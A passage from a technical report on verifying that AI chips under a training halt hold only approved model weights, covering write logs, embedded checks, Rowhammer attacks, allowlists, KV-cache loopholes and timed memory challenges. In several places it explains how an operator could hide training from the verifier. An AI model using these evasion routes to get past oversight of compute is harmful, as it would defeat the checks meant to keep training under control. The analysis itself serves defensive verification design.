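For this to work, the hardware would have to raise the counter before it allowed any write to the weights. Hua and colleagues require a new version number for each write to an address, but rely on the accelerator's own control logic to follow that rule. A GPU runs whatever program its owner supplies. If that program could choose the version number, it could write new weights under the old number, and the chip would give them valid tags.

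Resets are another weak point because MGX clears its internal state when it starts up. An operator could train, reset the chip, reload the approved weights and show the verifier a low number. The chip would need to keep a permanent count of its resets and include it in every signed statement.

To turn the counter into a log, the chip could add an entry each time the counter rises. If $R_n$ is the Merkle root of the weights after change number $n$ and $\tau_n$ is the time, the entry could be

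$$L_n = H(L_{n-1} \,\|\, n \,\|\, R_n \,\|\, \tau_n),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ again means joining values end to end. Each entry depends on the one before it, so the operator could not delete one without breaking the chain. The chip would sign only the latest entry, and the operator would supply the rest for the verifier to recompute. At about 100 bytes per entry, a chip that reloaded its model every hour would produce less than 1 MB of log a year.

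If a chip ran only inference, its log would be short, with one entry for each restart and each newly approved model, and every entry's root would be on the registered list. In-place training with 10,000 updates would add 10,000 entries with unregistered roots. The log would also reduce the false alarms that snapshots produce during restarts, because it would show what the chip loaded afterwards.

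The log would not cover training on weights stored elsewhere in memory. An accelerator might close this gap by refusing to multiply by anything outside the logged region, so that any model it ran would have to appear in the log. However, it would have to exempt the KV cache, because language models also multiply by the cache's contents, which change with every token. An operator could then store a second model's weights there and label them as cached text.

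### Checks hidden in the weights

A signed log is evidence only about writes that go through the chip, so tags are still necessary to catch changes made directly to the memory. These tags use memory bandwidth every time the chip reads the weights. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead for models with 4-bit and 8-bit weights by hiding most of the check inside the weights.

A 4-bit weight can take 16 values, and changing its lowest bit moves it by one step. SILK divides the weights into units of 512 and changes the lowest bits of a few weights in each unit so that the unit encodes a 36-bit check. Many sets of changes would work, so the software chooses the one that does the least damage and adjusts later weights to compensate. In the 4-bit models tested, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 0.4% on average.

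Hiding a check in the data it protects is circular, because adding the check changes the data. Qi and colleagues solve this by calculating each unit's check from that unit's upper bits and the previous unit's lowest bits, so the next unit's check covers the current unit's lowest bits. An ordinary 16-byte tag at the end of every 32 units covers anything left over. For a 4-bit version of the example model, these tags would take only about 0.7 GB.

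The chip checks the weights as they stream in. It can start calculating with a unit once the next unit has also passed, but it holds back the results until the final tag matches. When the chip read 4 bytes per clock cycle, SILK added 0.41% to the running time of one pass through the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights. A comparison scheme with separately stored tags added 1.95%, but SILK's checking circuit was about 28% larger.

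Qi and colleagues tested SILK in simulation and estimated its size and power with an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, but they did not make a chip. At the 600 MHz they assumed, its throughput of 4 bytes per cycle is 2.4 GB per second, less than a thousandth of an H100's memory bandwidth. A data-centre chip would need many such circuits working in parallel, and their total size and power are unknown.

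SILK assumes that trusted software adds the checks before the model reaches the chip. If the owner ran that software, the owner could also add valid checks to newly trained weights, so the verifier, or a device that both sides trust, would have to hold the key. Each key changes different bits, so two chips with different keys would hold different bytes for the same model. The registered hash would have to be computed from the weights before SILK altered them, and the verifier would need evidence that the trusted software had started from that version.

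### Changes that no log records

Memory can also change without a write. If a program repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells, the electrical disturbance can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of Rowhammer on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. The attack flipped up to eight bits, and in one test a single flip cut a neural network's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

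Nobody could train a large model this way, because training has to adjust billions of weights by chosen amounts. The effect matters mainly because it can defeat other protections. The Hacker News (2026) reported three further attacks in April, including one that corrupted a GPU's page tables and gave an ordinary program access to all of the GPU's memory. A read-only setting stored in a page table gives little protection if a program can alter that table.

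The usual defence is error correction, in which the memory stores a few extra bits with each small group of data. AMD's security bulletin *GPUHammer* says that the company's cards either repair or report a flipped bit. Error correction was the standard advice until August 2026, when Lin, Saileshwar and two colleagues announced GPUThor. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) describes it as the first Rowhammer attack to defeat error correction on NVIDIA GPUs. According to CyberInsider (2026), error correction detected but could not repair 387 double errors, and it wrongly "repaired" two triple errors without reporting a problem.

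Keyed tags would do better here, because a tag depends on every bit in the block and an attacker cannot predict the right one. The following table compares how each protection would respond:

| What happens to the weights | Error correction | Keyed tag | Write counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit flips in a group | Repairs it | Matches after the repair | Stays the same |
| Two bits flip in a group | Reports it | Fails | Stays the same |
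| Three or more bits flip in a group | May miss it | Fails | Stays the same |
| A program writes new weights through the chip | Accepts them | Matches, because the chip makes a new tag | Goes up |

A log without tags could therefore miss a disturbance error, and tags without a log could miss training.

So far, all the successful attacks have been on cards with GDDR6 memory, not HBM. Wccftech's *Research Reveals GPUHammer’s Capability To Destroy AI Model Accuracy* reports that GPUHammer produced no bit flips on the A100 or H100. According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA says that tests of GPUThor's methods on an older type of HBM also produced none. These results are encouraging for the H200 but don't prove it immune, especially since GPUThor produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer.

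OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources among researchers, advises its members to keep error correction on but not to treat it as a complete defence. It also passes on NVIDIA's advice to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets. A verifier would want those records too, because ordinary hardware faults can also flip bits and cause a hash check to fail. The Merkle tree would show which 1 MB block had changed, and the parties could compare that block with the registered copy. A single wrong bit would suggest a fault, while small changes to most of the weights in the block would look like training.

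### Weights fixed in silicon

The strongest way to keep weights constant is to make them part of the chip. Taalas, a Toronto company, stores a model's weights in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory sets when it makes the chip. No program can change the weights afterwards, so they stay constant without relying on a driver, a key or a counter.

Unlike SILK and MGX, this technology exists in hardware. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that the first test chip, HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights. TSMC makes the chip on a 6-nanometre process. At the same density, the example model would need about 88 chips, each holding a different part of the weights, so the factory would have to make 88 versions and the operator would need spares of each.

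The verifier would still have to confirm which weights the factory had put in the chips. A laboratory could take a few chips apart and read the weights, but this would reveal the model to the inspectors. The chip could instead hash its own ROM, but then the verifier would have to trust the hashing circuit.

The chip also needs writable memory for the KV cache and temporary results, and an operator could load an adapter into that memory and train it there. Even if the chip could only run the model forwards, the operator could train the adapter slowly by trying small random changes and keeping the ones that improve the answers.

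The main commercial drawback is that a new model needs new chips. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) puts the time from a finished model to silicon at two months. This would matter less under a halt, since operators would rarely have a new model to deploy. But if researchers found a dangerous flaw in an approved model, the operator could not correct the weights and would have to filter its outputs, add an adapter or replace the chips. If the parties withdrew approval for a model, inspectors would have to check that the operator had removed or destroyed every chip containing it.

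AMD announced in August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval. AMD (2026) plans to add Taalas's technology to its accelerator range and develop systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs. Those GPUs have ordinary writable memory and can train models, so a data centre with the combined systems would need the same checks on its GPUs as any other. A data centre with only hard-wired chips would have far less hardware capable of training.

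## Approved-weight lists in a cluster serving many models and adapters

Unlike the weights on a hard-wired chip, those on a chip in an ordinary data centre can change many times a day for legitimate reasons, and two servers running the same model can hold different bytes. A verifier who compared every chip with one registered hash would get constant false alarms. The obvious remedy is an allowlist, an agreed list of hashes of the weights and adapters that operators may load. To be useful, the list must account for every change that serving software makes to a model after reading it from a file.

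### What serving software does to weights

vLLM, the open-source program that Tinfoil uses, doesn't simply copy a model file into GPU memory. Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, list the steps:

1. Join related matrices (tables of weights) into one.
2. Transpose or reshape them.
3. Select the parts that this GPU needs.
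4. Cut out this GPU's slice.
5. Copy the slice into a temporary buffer.
6. Quantize it if required, and pad or rearrange it to suit the GPU.
7. Copy the result to its final place in memory.

Only the quantization in step 6 changes the weights' values, but rearranging the weights also changes their hash. Other events change a GPU's memory after the model has loaded.

| Event | Effect on a GPU's memory | What the allowlist needs |
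|---|---|---|
| Splitting a model across GPUs | Each GPU holds a different piece | A hash for each piece |
| Reordering or padding | The same weights appear in a different order | The program that reordered them |
| Quantization | The weights have new values | The program and its settings |
| Swapping models | One approved model replaces another | A check at every load |
| Loading an adapter | New weights appear beside the base model | A separate entry for the adapter |
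| Copying experts | Parts of a model move between GPUs | A hash for each expert |
| Restarting from a snapshot | Weights return from a saved memory image | An entry for the image, or a new hash after the restart |

SGLang, another serving program, already has a small allowlist of weight storage formats, though its purpose is reliability. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes how a restarted SGLang engine can reuse weights still in GPU memory. The engine does this only for formats the developers have verified, which so far are unquantized weights and one kind of 8-bit weights. Other formats rearrange the weights or keep some information about them elsewhere, so reusing weights in those formats could produce wrong answers without warning.

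A verifier can't always tell what a model computes from the bytes in GPU memory. A stored weight of 50 means 0.5 if the scale factor is 0.01, but 1.0 if it is 0.02. An operator could change a model's behaviour by changing only the scale factors, so the hash has to cover them wherever the program keeps them.

### One model in two versions

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is a convenient example because its weights are public. It has 80 layers and about 70 billion weights, which take 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 70 GB at 8 bits. Both versions fit on the example server, but the 700-billion-weight model does not fit at 16 bits.

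In each layer, three matrices produce the queries, keys and values that the model uses to decide which earlier tokens matter. The query matrix has 8,192 rows and the key and value matrices have 1,024 each, with 8,192 weights per row. On eight GPUs, each gets 1,024 query rows, 128 key rows and 128 value rows, which vLLM joins into one block of 1,280 rows. No continuous stretch of the original file matches this block.

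Llama's keys and values come in eight groups, so splitting the model across 16 GPUs would give pairs of GPUs the same key and value rows but different query rows, rather than simply halving each piece. Hao and colleagues use this kind of case to show why writing the rules by hand for every model is impractical.

Their solution is to give vLLM's loading code a dummy matrix that has a shape but no data, and record every operation the code performs on it as a "sharding plan" for each GPU. They built it to speed up weight transfers, but such a plan could also be the first part of an approved conversion program. Operations such as slicing and transposing can only select and rearrange weights, so a reviewer could confirm that the plan introduces no new values. The plan stops before quantization, which would need its own approved program.

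The entries for Llama 3.1 70B on eight GPUs would then be:

| | 16-bit version | 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the original file | The same for both | The same for both |
| Conversion program | Join and split | Join, split and quantize |
| Size of each piece, excluding scale factors | 17.5 GB | 8.75 GB |
| Expected hashes | 8 | 8 different ones |

Suppose three of the original weights are 0.500, −1.270 and 0.031. A simple quantization program might divide them by 0.01, so that the largest has magnitude 127, and round the results to 50, −127 and 3. Anyone who runs the same program on the same file should get the same integers, and so the same hash. The entry has to specify everything that affects the rounding. Some methods use sample text to decide how to round, so their entries would have to include that text.

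Accepting weights that are only close to the expected ones would be risky. If the verifier accepted any value within one step of the original, the owner could choose whether to round each weight up or down, and seventy billion such choices would leave a lot of room to hide the results of training.

### Registering versions or recomputing them

The verifier could compute the expected hashes for every version in advance, or wait until a chip reports an unknown hash and then rerun the approved conversion to check for a match.

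Registering hashes for every configuration in advance makes the checks very fast. Llama 3.1 70B on two, four or eight GPUs, at both precisions, needs 28 hashes, totaling less than 1 KB. Keeping the hashes up to date takes more work, because a new release of the serving software can change the order or padding of the weights and make the old hashes useless. The shuffling in CloakLM would require a separate set of hashes for each server unless the verifier knew the random seed.

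Recomputing deals with unexpected versions, but it takes time for each one and requires access to the original weights. Tinfoil took just over four minutes to pack and hash a 183 GB model, so a 140 GB model would take about three minutes at the same speed. A company with 50 models of this size and six versions of each would need about 15 hours on one machine for every software release that changed the layout.

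Under either method, someone has to run each conversion at least once on a machine the verifier trusts. Otherwise, the owner could train a new model and register its hashes as the 8-bit version of an old one. For a private model, the conversion could run on the kind of isolated cluster Shavit proposes for checking training transcripts.

It would make sense to combine the two by recomputing each new version when it first appears and keeping its hashes for later checks. The parties could also agree to change the serving software only every few months, except for security fixes.

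### Approved weights that keep moving

Many large models are mixtures of experts, whose layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Some experts are much busier than others, so vLLM can spread the load by moving experts between GPUs. By default it does this every 3,000 steps, which would be every 75 seconds if each step took 25 milliseconds. It can also keep spare copies of busy experts. For DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, one spare expert per GPU takes about 2.4 GB of memory, according to vLLM. A newer feature from vLLM (2026) changes the number of workers while the service is running, which redistributes the experts again.

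A hash of everything on one GPU would change whenever an expert moved on or off it. The list could instead have a separate hash for each expert. Qwen3-235B, one of the models that Hao and colleagues tested, has 94 layers with 128 experts each, so it would need 12,032 hashes, or about 385 KB. The verifier would check that the hash of every expert in memory was on the list for that layer, and that no expert was missing from the model as a whole.

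A check made while an expert is being moved could find it only partly copied. The chip would have to finish the copy before computing the hash, without giving the operator time to replace anything else. A write counter like one that could be built on MGX would also go up with every move, so its log would need to identify each expert moved and show that the expert's hash was on the list.

Operators can also save money by swapping whole models in and out. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Ant Group that moves an idle model's weights to the host's memory and lends its GPUs to another model. The paper reports a simulation that replayed a week of requests to 1,100 GPUs serving mostly low-traffic models. If each model gave up its GPUs after a minute without requests, a GPU would return to its original model about 99 times a day. With a five-minute wait, it would return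 16 times a day, but the share of GPU time available to lend would fall from 48% to 37%, before allowing for limits on users' waiting time.

Each time a model returns from the host's memory to the GPUs, it should count as a new load, because the operator may have changed the host's copy. The log entries would take up little space, but the hashing has to be fast. Shi and colleagues restored GLM-5.2, a 373 GB model split across eight GPUs, in about four seconds. A management processor that hashed 1 GB per second would take 47 seconds to check each GPU's share. Either the GPU's main processor would have to do the hashing, or operators would have to agree to swap models less often.

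Restarts are also common. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks on an NVIDIA cluster running about 150 model copies. Each copy restarted about twice a week on average, and the median restart took 3.5 minutes.

To shorten these interruptions, NVIDIA's Dynamo serving system can save a snapshot of a running program and restore it after a failure. If the snapshot includes the weights, the system loads them from the snapshot instead of the original model file. Checking the original file with dm-verity would then not verify the weights in use. The verifier would need to add the snapshot to the approved list or have the GPU hash the weights again after the restart.

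Dynamo's GPU Memory Service, another recovery feature that could help with verification, keeps the weights in place when the serving program crashes. One program gets permission to write the weights, loads them, and commits them. After that, serving programs can only read them, and an attempted write causes a hardware fault before anything changes. No program can get write permission again until every reader has disconnected.

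The moment of commitment would be a good time to compare the weights with the allowlist. NVIDIA designed the service for recovery, and it never reads the memory itself, so another approved program would have to compute the hash. All of this is also ordinary software on the owner's computer, so a verifier would need evidence that it was running unmodified, such as attestation that it ran inside a confidential VM.

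### Adapters beside the model or merged into it

The most common type of adapter, LoRA, changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

For Llama's query matrix, which is 8,192 by 8,192, a rank-16 adapter has an 8,192-by-16 matrix $B$ and a 16-by-8,192 matrix $A$. Together they contain $2 \times 8{,}192 \times 16 = 262{,}144$ numbers, or 0.39% of the 67 million in $W$. Adapting both the query matrix and an equally large output matrix in all 80 layers takes 42 million numbers, or 84 MB at 16 bits each. KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService* gives a typical range of 50 to 500 MB, which includes this size.

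The operator can merge an adapter into the base model or load it separately. As a small example, take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0.2\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Merging replaces $W$ with

$$W+BA=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.1\\0.2&1.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

For an input of (1, 1), the merged matrix gives (1.2, 1.4). If the operator loads the adapter separately, the software adds $Wx$ = (1, 1) and $BAx$ = (0.2, 0.4) and gets the same answer. Only merging changes $W$, altering all four of its numbers and therefore its hash.

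If an adapter is merged into the base model, an approved merging program must produce a full set of new hashes from the registered base and adapter. The simplest rule would be to forbid merging. Operators with many adapters would lose little, because they can load the adapters separately and have all their customers share one copy of the base weights.

The chip must also hash the memory that holds the adapters. Each adapter can have the same kind of entry as a model, with the hash of its file, a conversion program and the expected hash of each piece. The entry should also record the adapter's layout. When a vLLM server accepts two layouts at once, it relies on the operator to specify which one an adapter uses, and a mistake produces garbage output without an error.

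A log of loaded adapters has to include a hash of each adapter's contents, because names are not enough to identify them. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains how to load an adapter into a running server, or have the server fetch it when a request first mentions its name. An operator can also load new weights under an existing name, which is common in reinforcement learning. An example in the documentation derives the adapter's ID number from its name, so a log of names and IDs would show no change. The documentation warns against enabling runtime loading in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. The operator of a declared inference server might well describe it as one, so the verifier would want to approve the setting that enables runtime loading too.

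### Approving thousands of adapters

The list would stay small, since 200,000 adapter hashes take up only 6.4 MB, but deciding what to approve could take a long time. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service. One reviewer working full time and spending ten minutes on each of 200,000 adapters would need about 20 years.

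Under a complete ban on training, nobody would need to review adapters individually. Operators would register the adapters they already had and add no more to the list. The draft treaty would allow training runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP without approval, so new adapters would keep appearing.

An adapter's size is weak evidence of how much compute was used to train it. Training takes roughly four operations per base weight for each token, two to run the model forwards and two to carry the error back. For Llama 3.1 70B and 10 million tokens of training text, this comes to $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, far below the treaty's threshold. Training an adapter of the same size, 84 MB, on 36 billion tokens would exceed the threshold.

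For small runs, one option is to register adapters automatically and audit some of them later. The operator would submit each adapter's hash and training record, and its servers could start using the adapter within seconds. As with sampled blocks of weights, auditing 300 adapters at random would probably catch a violation affecting 1% of them, but would have only a 0.15% chance of finding a single bad one among 200,000. Unusually large or secretive customers might therefore deserve closer attention.

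Jin and colleagues' system, AFTune, suggests how such an audit could work. During fine-tuning, the provider records hashes of the model's state at regular intervals. An auditor later chooses a few layers and training steps, and an enclave recomputes only those and compares the results, without showing the auditor the weights. Only recomputing every step would give certainty, but an owner who invented a large part of the record would probably be caught.

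AFTune assumes that its enclave is secure, which is a weak assumption when the owner may be a state. As with Shavit's transcripts, the auditor would also need to know that the adapter started from agreed values and not from values produced by earlier, undeclared training.

Who should approve weights is partly a political question, because a company would not want to show its customers' training data to a rival government. Its own government's regulator could hold the records, while the rival government saw only the hashes and chose which adapters to audit in a neutral facility. Fast approval would matter most in an emergency, such as when an operator needs an adapter to fix a dangerous flaw in a model. Waiting a week for permission could then be worse than allowing the adapter immediately and auditing it afterwards.

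### The cache cannot go on a list

For every token, the KV cache stores a key and a value for each of Llama 3.1 70B's eight groups in all 80 layers. Each key or value contains 128 numbers, so the total is

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 = 163{,}840$$

numbers, or about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits. Thirteen conversations of 32,768 tokens each would take up as much memory as the 16-bit weights. Other models need less. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues, for instance, use an example with 64 KiB per token, a fifth as much.

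Nobody can list the approved contents of this memory in advance, because they depend on what users write. Even the same text can produce slightly different numbers, since a GPU's rounding may depend on which requests it processes together.

The cache would be a minor gap if it could hold only a record of users' text, but it can do much more. When the model processes a token, it compares the token's query $q$ with every cached key $k_i$ and uses the results to combine the cached values $v_i$:

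$$\text{output}=\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{128}}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{128}}}.$$

The keys and values multiply new inputs in much the same way as ordinary weights do. The attention formula works equally well if the keys and values don't come from any text, so someone can choose them by training.

In 2021, Li and Liang introduced prefix-tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short sequence of keys and values that the model treats as if they came before the user's text. On a task of turning tables into text, it worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model while training about 0.1% as many numbers as the model contained. In *Cartridges* (2025), Eyuboglu and colleagues trained caches to replace long documents.

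For Llama 3.1 70B, a trained 100-token prefix would contain 16 million numbers and take up 33 MB, which would be easy to hide in a cache of several hundred gigabytes. The operator could also load the prefix from elsewhere, because serving systems already save and reload caches. ModelLess, for example, can copy the caches of unfinished requests to the host's memory and restore them later.

An approved program could attach a keyed tag to every block of cache it saved and refuse to reload a block without a valid tag. This would keep out trained prefixes as long as the program was intact and the operator didn't have the key. The verifier could also use a trusted cluster to recompute a random sample of cached conversations from their text. A trained prefix would probably fail this test, because no text is likely to produce the same numbers.

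### Weights that arrive from a trainer

Serving software used in reinforcement learning has a legitimate reason to accept new weights while it is running, because the model that generates rollouts must be updated to match the latest training step. The same programs that serve customers include the functions for these updates.

In vLLM, a training program opens a connection to the server, announces an update, sends the new weights and then finishes the update. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* describes six ways of sending the weights, including one that sends only patches. The final step can also quantize the received weights (vLLM, 2026). SGLang can load new weights from a disk, from memory on the same machine or over a network. NVIDIA's Dynamo lets users pause a chosen worker, update its weights and resume it.

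Weight updates can take only seconds. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports that updating Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, takes several minutes from disk and about 50 seconds with a common network method. Hao and colleagues updated the same model in 7.53 seconds, sending 7.9 TB from 32 training servers to 16 inference servers. At that speed, an operator would lose almost no time by swapping out the approved weights between hourly checks.

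A log of only the model files read at startup would miss all of this. Some updates never involve a file. Shi and colleagues describe a setup where only the serving engines hold the latest weights, and a new engine copies them from one already running. The source engine must first show that its saved copy matches its GPU memory and that it has produced a successful answer. Those rules prevent engines from copying empty or outdated weights, but a verifier would also want the copy's hash to be on the allowlist.

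The existing records of updates are useful but don't go far enough:

- vLLM reports a version label for its weights, but an operator can change the label without changing the weights.
- verl's *Delta Weight Sync* describes updates that overwrite only the changed weights. A checksum confirms that each patch arrived intact, but not that anyone approved it.
- Fireworks AI keeps a ledger of every snapshot a deployment has loaded, with the time each copy of the model finished loading it. The ledger identifies a snapshot by the name the customer supplied.

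zhaochenyang20, in *[Feature] Refactor Refit Unit Tests with SHA256 Verification*, proposed hashing SGLang's weights after every kind of update to catch silent errors in reinforcement learning. The proposal is for software tests, but a treaty log needs much the same measurement. Combined with a ledger like the one at Fireworks AI, these hashes would show which weights were on each GPU and when they arrived. Each hash must cover the complete piece of the model in GPU memory, because the hash of a patch does not identify the model it produces.

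The log should also record failed updates. If an update fails partway through, vLLM may hold a mixture of old and new weights while the server still reports that it is healthy. The mixture would match nothing on the allowlist, and without a record of the failure it would look like an undeclared model.

Under a halt, most servers would not need live updates, so the simplest policy would be to turn them off and include that setting in the attested configuration. In vLLM, this would mean turning off developer mode, which enables the web functions for updating weights, and the optional control service, which offers the same functions by another route. Adapter loading has a separate setting that would also need to be off. Operators who needed to replace one approved model with another without a restart could use an update function that hashes the new weights and prevents the server from using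 any that are not on the approved list.

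## Timed memory challenges and verified memory wipes

An allowlist only helps if the hashes compared with it are correct, and every method so far has relied on firmware or software in the owner's machine to compute them. A verifier who trusts neither can instead request bytes at a random location and time the response, because data in a nearby memory chip arrives sooner than data from another server.

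### Asking for bytes against the clock

In what Cankaya calls a memory challenge, the verifier puts its own device, a probe, on the server's network connection. The probe sends the server an unpredictable memory address, times the reply, and passes on only a hash of the reply. A trusted cluster can later check that hash against the registered weights, so the verifier never sees the weights.

The deadline has to be too short for the server to fetch the data from somewhere else. Cankaya gives these typical times:

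| Where the data is | Time to read it |
|---|---|
| The server's own ordinary memory (DRAM) | 70 to 200 nanoseconds |
| Another server's memory | 1 to 2 microseconds |
| A very fast solid-state drive | 3 to 6 microseconds |

The time for reading from another server assumes RDMA, which lets one server read another's memory directly over a fast network. The extra microsecond or two is about ten times the timing noise of a well-tuned network card, so a probe right beside the server should detect it. To Cankaya's knowledge, however, nobody has demonstrated a network probe that can distinguish one server's memory from another's. A probe further away, behind several switches, would be cheaper than one probe per server, but it might show only that the data is somewhere in a group of servers.

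For the example server, the verifier would ask for a few bytes at a time from random positions in the 700 GB of weights. An operator who had moved the weights to another server would answer too late, and nobody can recompute a trained weight in a microsecond. A long run of fast, correct answers is therefore evidence that the weights are still on the server, and it doesn't depend on a signing key that the operator might have stolen.

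The operator has two ways to weaken this evidence. Trained weights are not perfectly random, so the operator may be able to compress some of them and unpack the requested bytes in time. More seriously, the operator could keep the declared weights nearby in the server's ordinary memory, answer every challenge from that copy, and train something else in HBM.

### Telling GPU memory from host memory

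A test that makes the GPU read a large amount of data can catch this, because HBM delivers data much faster than the PCIe link to the host. In Monfared and colleagues' version, the challenger first fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data. It then sends fresh random numbers at unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart. The GPU has to hash these numbers together with data from scattered places in the 60 GB block, using Argon2id, a hash function designed to use a lot of memory.

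Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the host's memory than when it was in HBM. In another experiment, a model with 72 billion weights ran on the same GPU and left too little room for the block, so part of the block spilled into the host's memory and the answers became visibly slower. Between challenges, the test used almost no power and barely slowed the models that were running.

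The main drawback is that the GPU can't use the 60 GB for anything else. On the example server, the weights could partly serve the same purpose, because the verifier could ask the GPUs to hash random pieces of them and have a trusted cluster repeat the calculation.

Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators, not proofs. They set no formal threshold for a late answer and did not measure how often an honest operator would fail the test or a dishonest one would pass. They also try to tie the answer to the hardware through small rounding differences, but these identify only the model of GPU, so an identical GPU elsewhere could compute the answer. They accept this limitation under their assumptions, but a treaty verifier couldn't, because a data centre may contain thousands of identical GPUs.

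Timing can also provide evidence about which code a GPU is running. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to do this without security features in the GPU. As Cankaya summarises it, a checksum program occupies all of the GPU's cores and registers, which forces the data it is checking into HBM. An enclave on the host processor times the result. In such schemes, a tampered program should need extra steps and finish late. A verifier could use this kind of check before trusting a program on the GPU to hash the weights.

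Ivanov and colleagues concluded that SAGE was already practical, but its limits matter more under a treaty. The checksum program has to run close to as fast as possible on the particular GPU, or a cheater can hide extra steps in the spare time, so each new GPU would need its own version. Ecosyste.ms lists an NVIDIA A100 as a requirement for the published code. Several attacks defeated SWATT, an earlier scheme for simpler devices. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) attribute this mainly to an ad hoc checksum and time limit in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. SAGE also keeps its clock in an Intel SGX enclave, and cheap interposers have since broken Intel's enclaves, so a treaty verifier would want the clock in its own device.

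### What fits in the spare 428 GB

Even a perfect challenge to the weights leaves 428 GB of HBM unexamined. Training commonly uses mixed precision, which stores some numbers in 16 bits and others in 32. With the Adam optimizer, each parameter (another word for a weight) then needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for Adam's two running averages. The spare memory could therefore hold the training state of at most

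$$\frac{428 \times 10^9}{16} \approx 27 \text{ billion parameters}.$$

This leaves no room for activations (the intermediate results that training must keep until it works backwards through the layers) or for honest users' KV cache, so the real limit would be lower.

The limit also applies only to a single isolated server. Ten servers that pooled their spare memory could hold the training state for 267 billion parameters. If a server had 2 TB of slower host memory (an illustrative figure), using it for training would make room for another 125 billion parameters. The limit would barely constrain adapter training, because an adapter with 42 million parameters, the size worked out earlier for Llama 3.1 70B, needs only 0.7 GB for its own training state.

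The verifier could shrink the space by making the operator fill part of it with random noise and challenging the noise along with the weights. Each gigabyte of noise takes up room that could hold the training state of about 62 million parameters or about 5,000 tokens of KV cache. With 300 GB of noise, the remaining 128 GB could still hold the training state of 8 billion parameters, while the maximum cache would shrink from about two million tokens to 625,000. An operator might accept a smaller cache at night but ask for the memory back in the morning.

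The verifier can't fill the memory that the cache is using. In principle, having the GPU serve through a cryptographically obfuscated program, whose working data always looks like noise, might let the verifier challenge all the memory without interrupting the service. But the known ways of doing this would add an enormous amount of computation to every token. In practice, a verifier who wants to check all the memory has to stop the service first.

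### Filling memory with data that is slow to recompute

A proof of secure erasure is a protocol in which a device shows that it has overwritten its memory. Researchers developed these proofs to clear malware from cheap internet-connected devices. If the device has to fill its memory with incompressible data, it has no room left for malware or, on inference hardware, for a half-trained model.

Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, trace verified memory erasure to a 2010 protocol by Perito and Tsudik. The verifier sent as much random data as the device could hold, and the device computed a keyed hash of the data. The last bits to arrive were the key, so the device couldn't start hashing early and discard data. Sending that much data can be slow. A 2011 design sent a short random seed and made the device generate the data itself, but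 the computing time grew with the square of the memory size. A faster design from 2014 could provably erase only 1/32 of the memory.

If the data is generated from a seed, a cheater can keep only the seed, leave the memory free, and recompute whatever the verifier asks for. The data must therefore be slow to recompute. A simple chain, in which each value is the hash of the one before, doesn't work because the cheater could free half the memory by storing every second value and compute any missing value with a single hash.

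Bursuc and colleagues replace the chain with a graph, a network of points joined by one-way links. The value stored for point $v$, called its label, is

$$L(v)=H(v\,\|\,L(p_1)\,\|\dots\|\,L(p_k)),$$

where $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the points that lead into $v$. They designed the graph so that throwing away labels never becomes cheap. If a cheater stores only some of the labels, then for at least as many points as it has left out, recomputing the label takes a long sequence of hashes, one after another. Call the minimum length of that sequence $\gamma$. If the cheater can compute only $q$ hashes before the deadline, the protocol is secure as long as $q<\gamma$.

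The verifier then asks for labels at random, one at a time. If the memory should hold $m$ labels and the cheater has kept room for only $s$, its chance of answering $r$ challenges correctly is at most about

$$\left(\frac{s}{m}\right)^r.$$

In an example from the paper, malware occupies 6 KB of a 100 KB device. It has up to a 94% chance of surviving a single challenge, but less than a 0.1% chance of surviving 112.

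Earlier proofs assumed that the device could not communicate with anyone who might help it, which in practice could mean putting it in a metal cage. Bursuc and colleagues allow a helper with unlimited memory and computing power, provided that it is too far away to answer before the deadline. This is much closer to conditions in a data centre, although a helper there may be in the next rack and might be near enough to answer in time.

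Until recently, these protocols ran only on very small machines. Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven of them on three microcontrollers and found that they were practical, although slow devices could take several seconds. No protocol was best in every setting. The largest device had 440 KB of memory, while the example server has 2.6 million times as much in HBM alone.

### Amodo Design's tests

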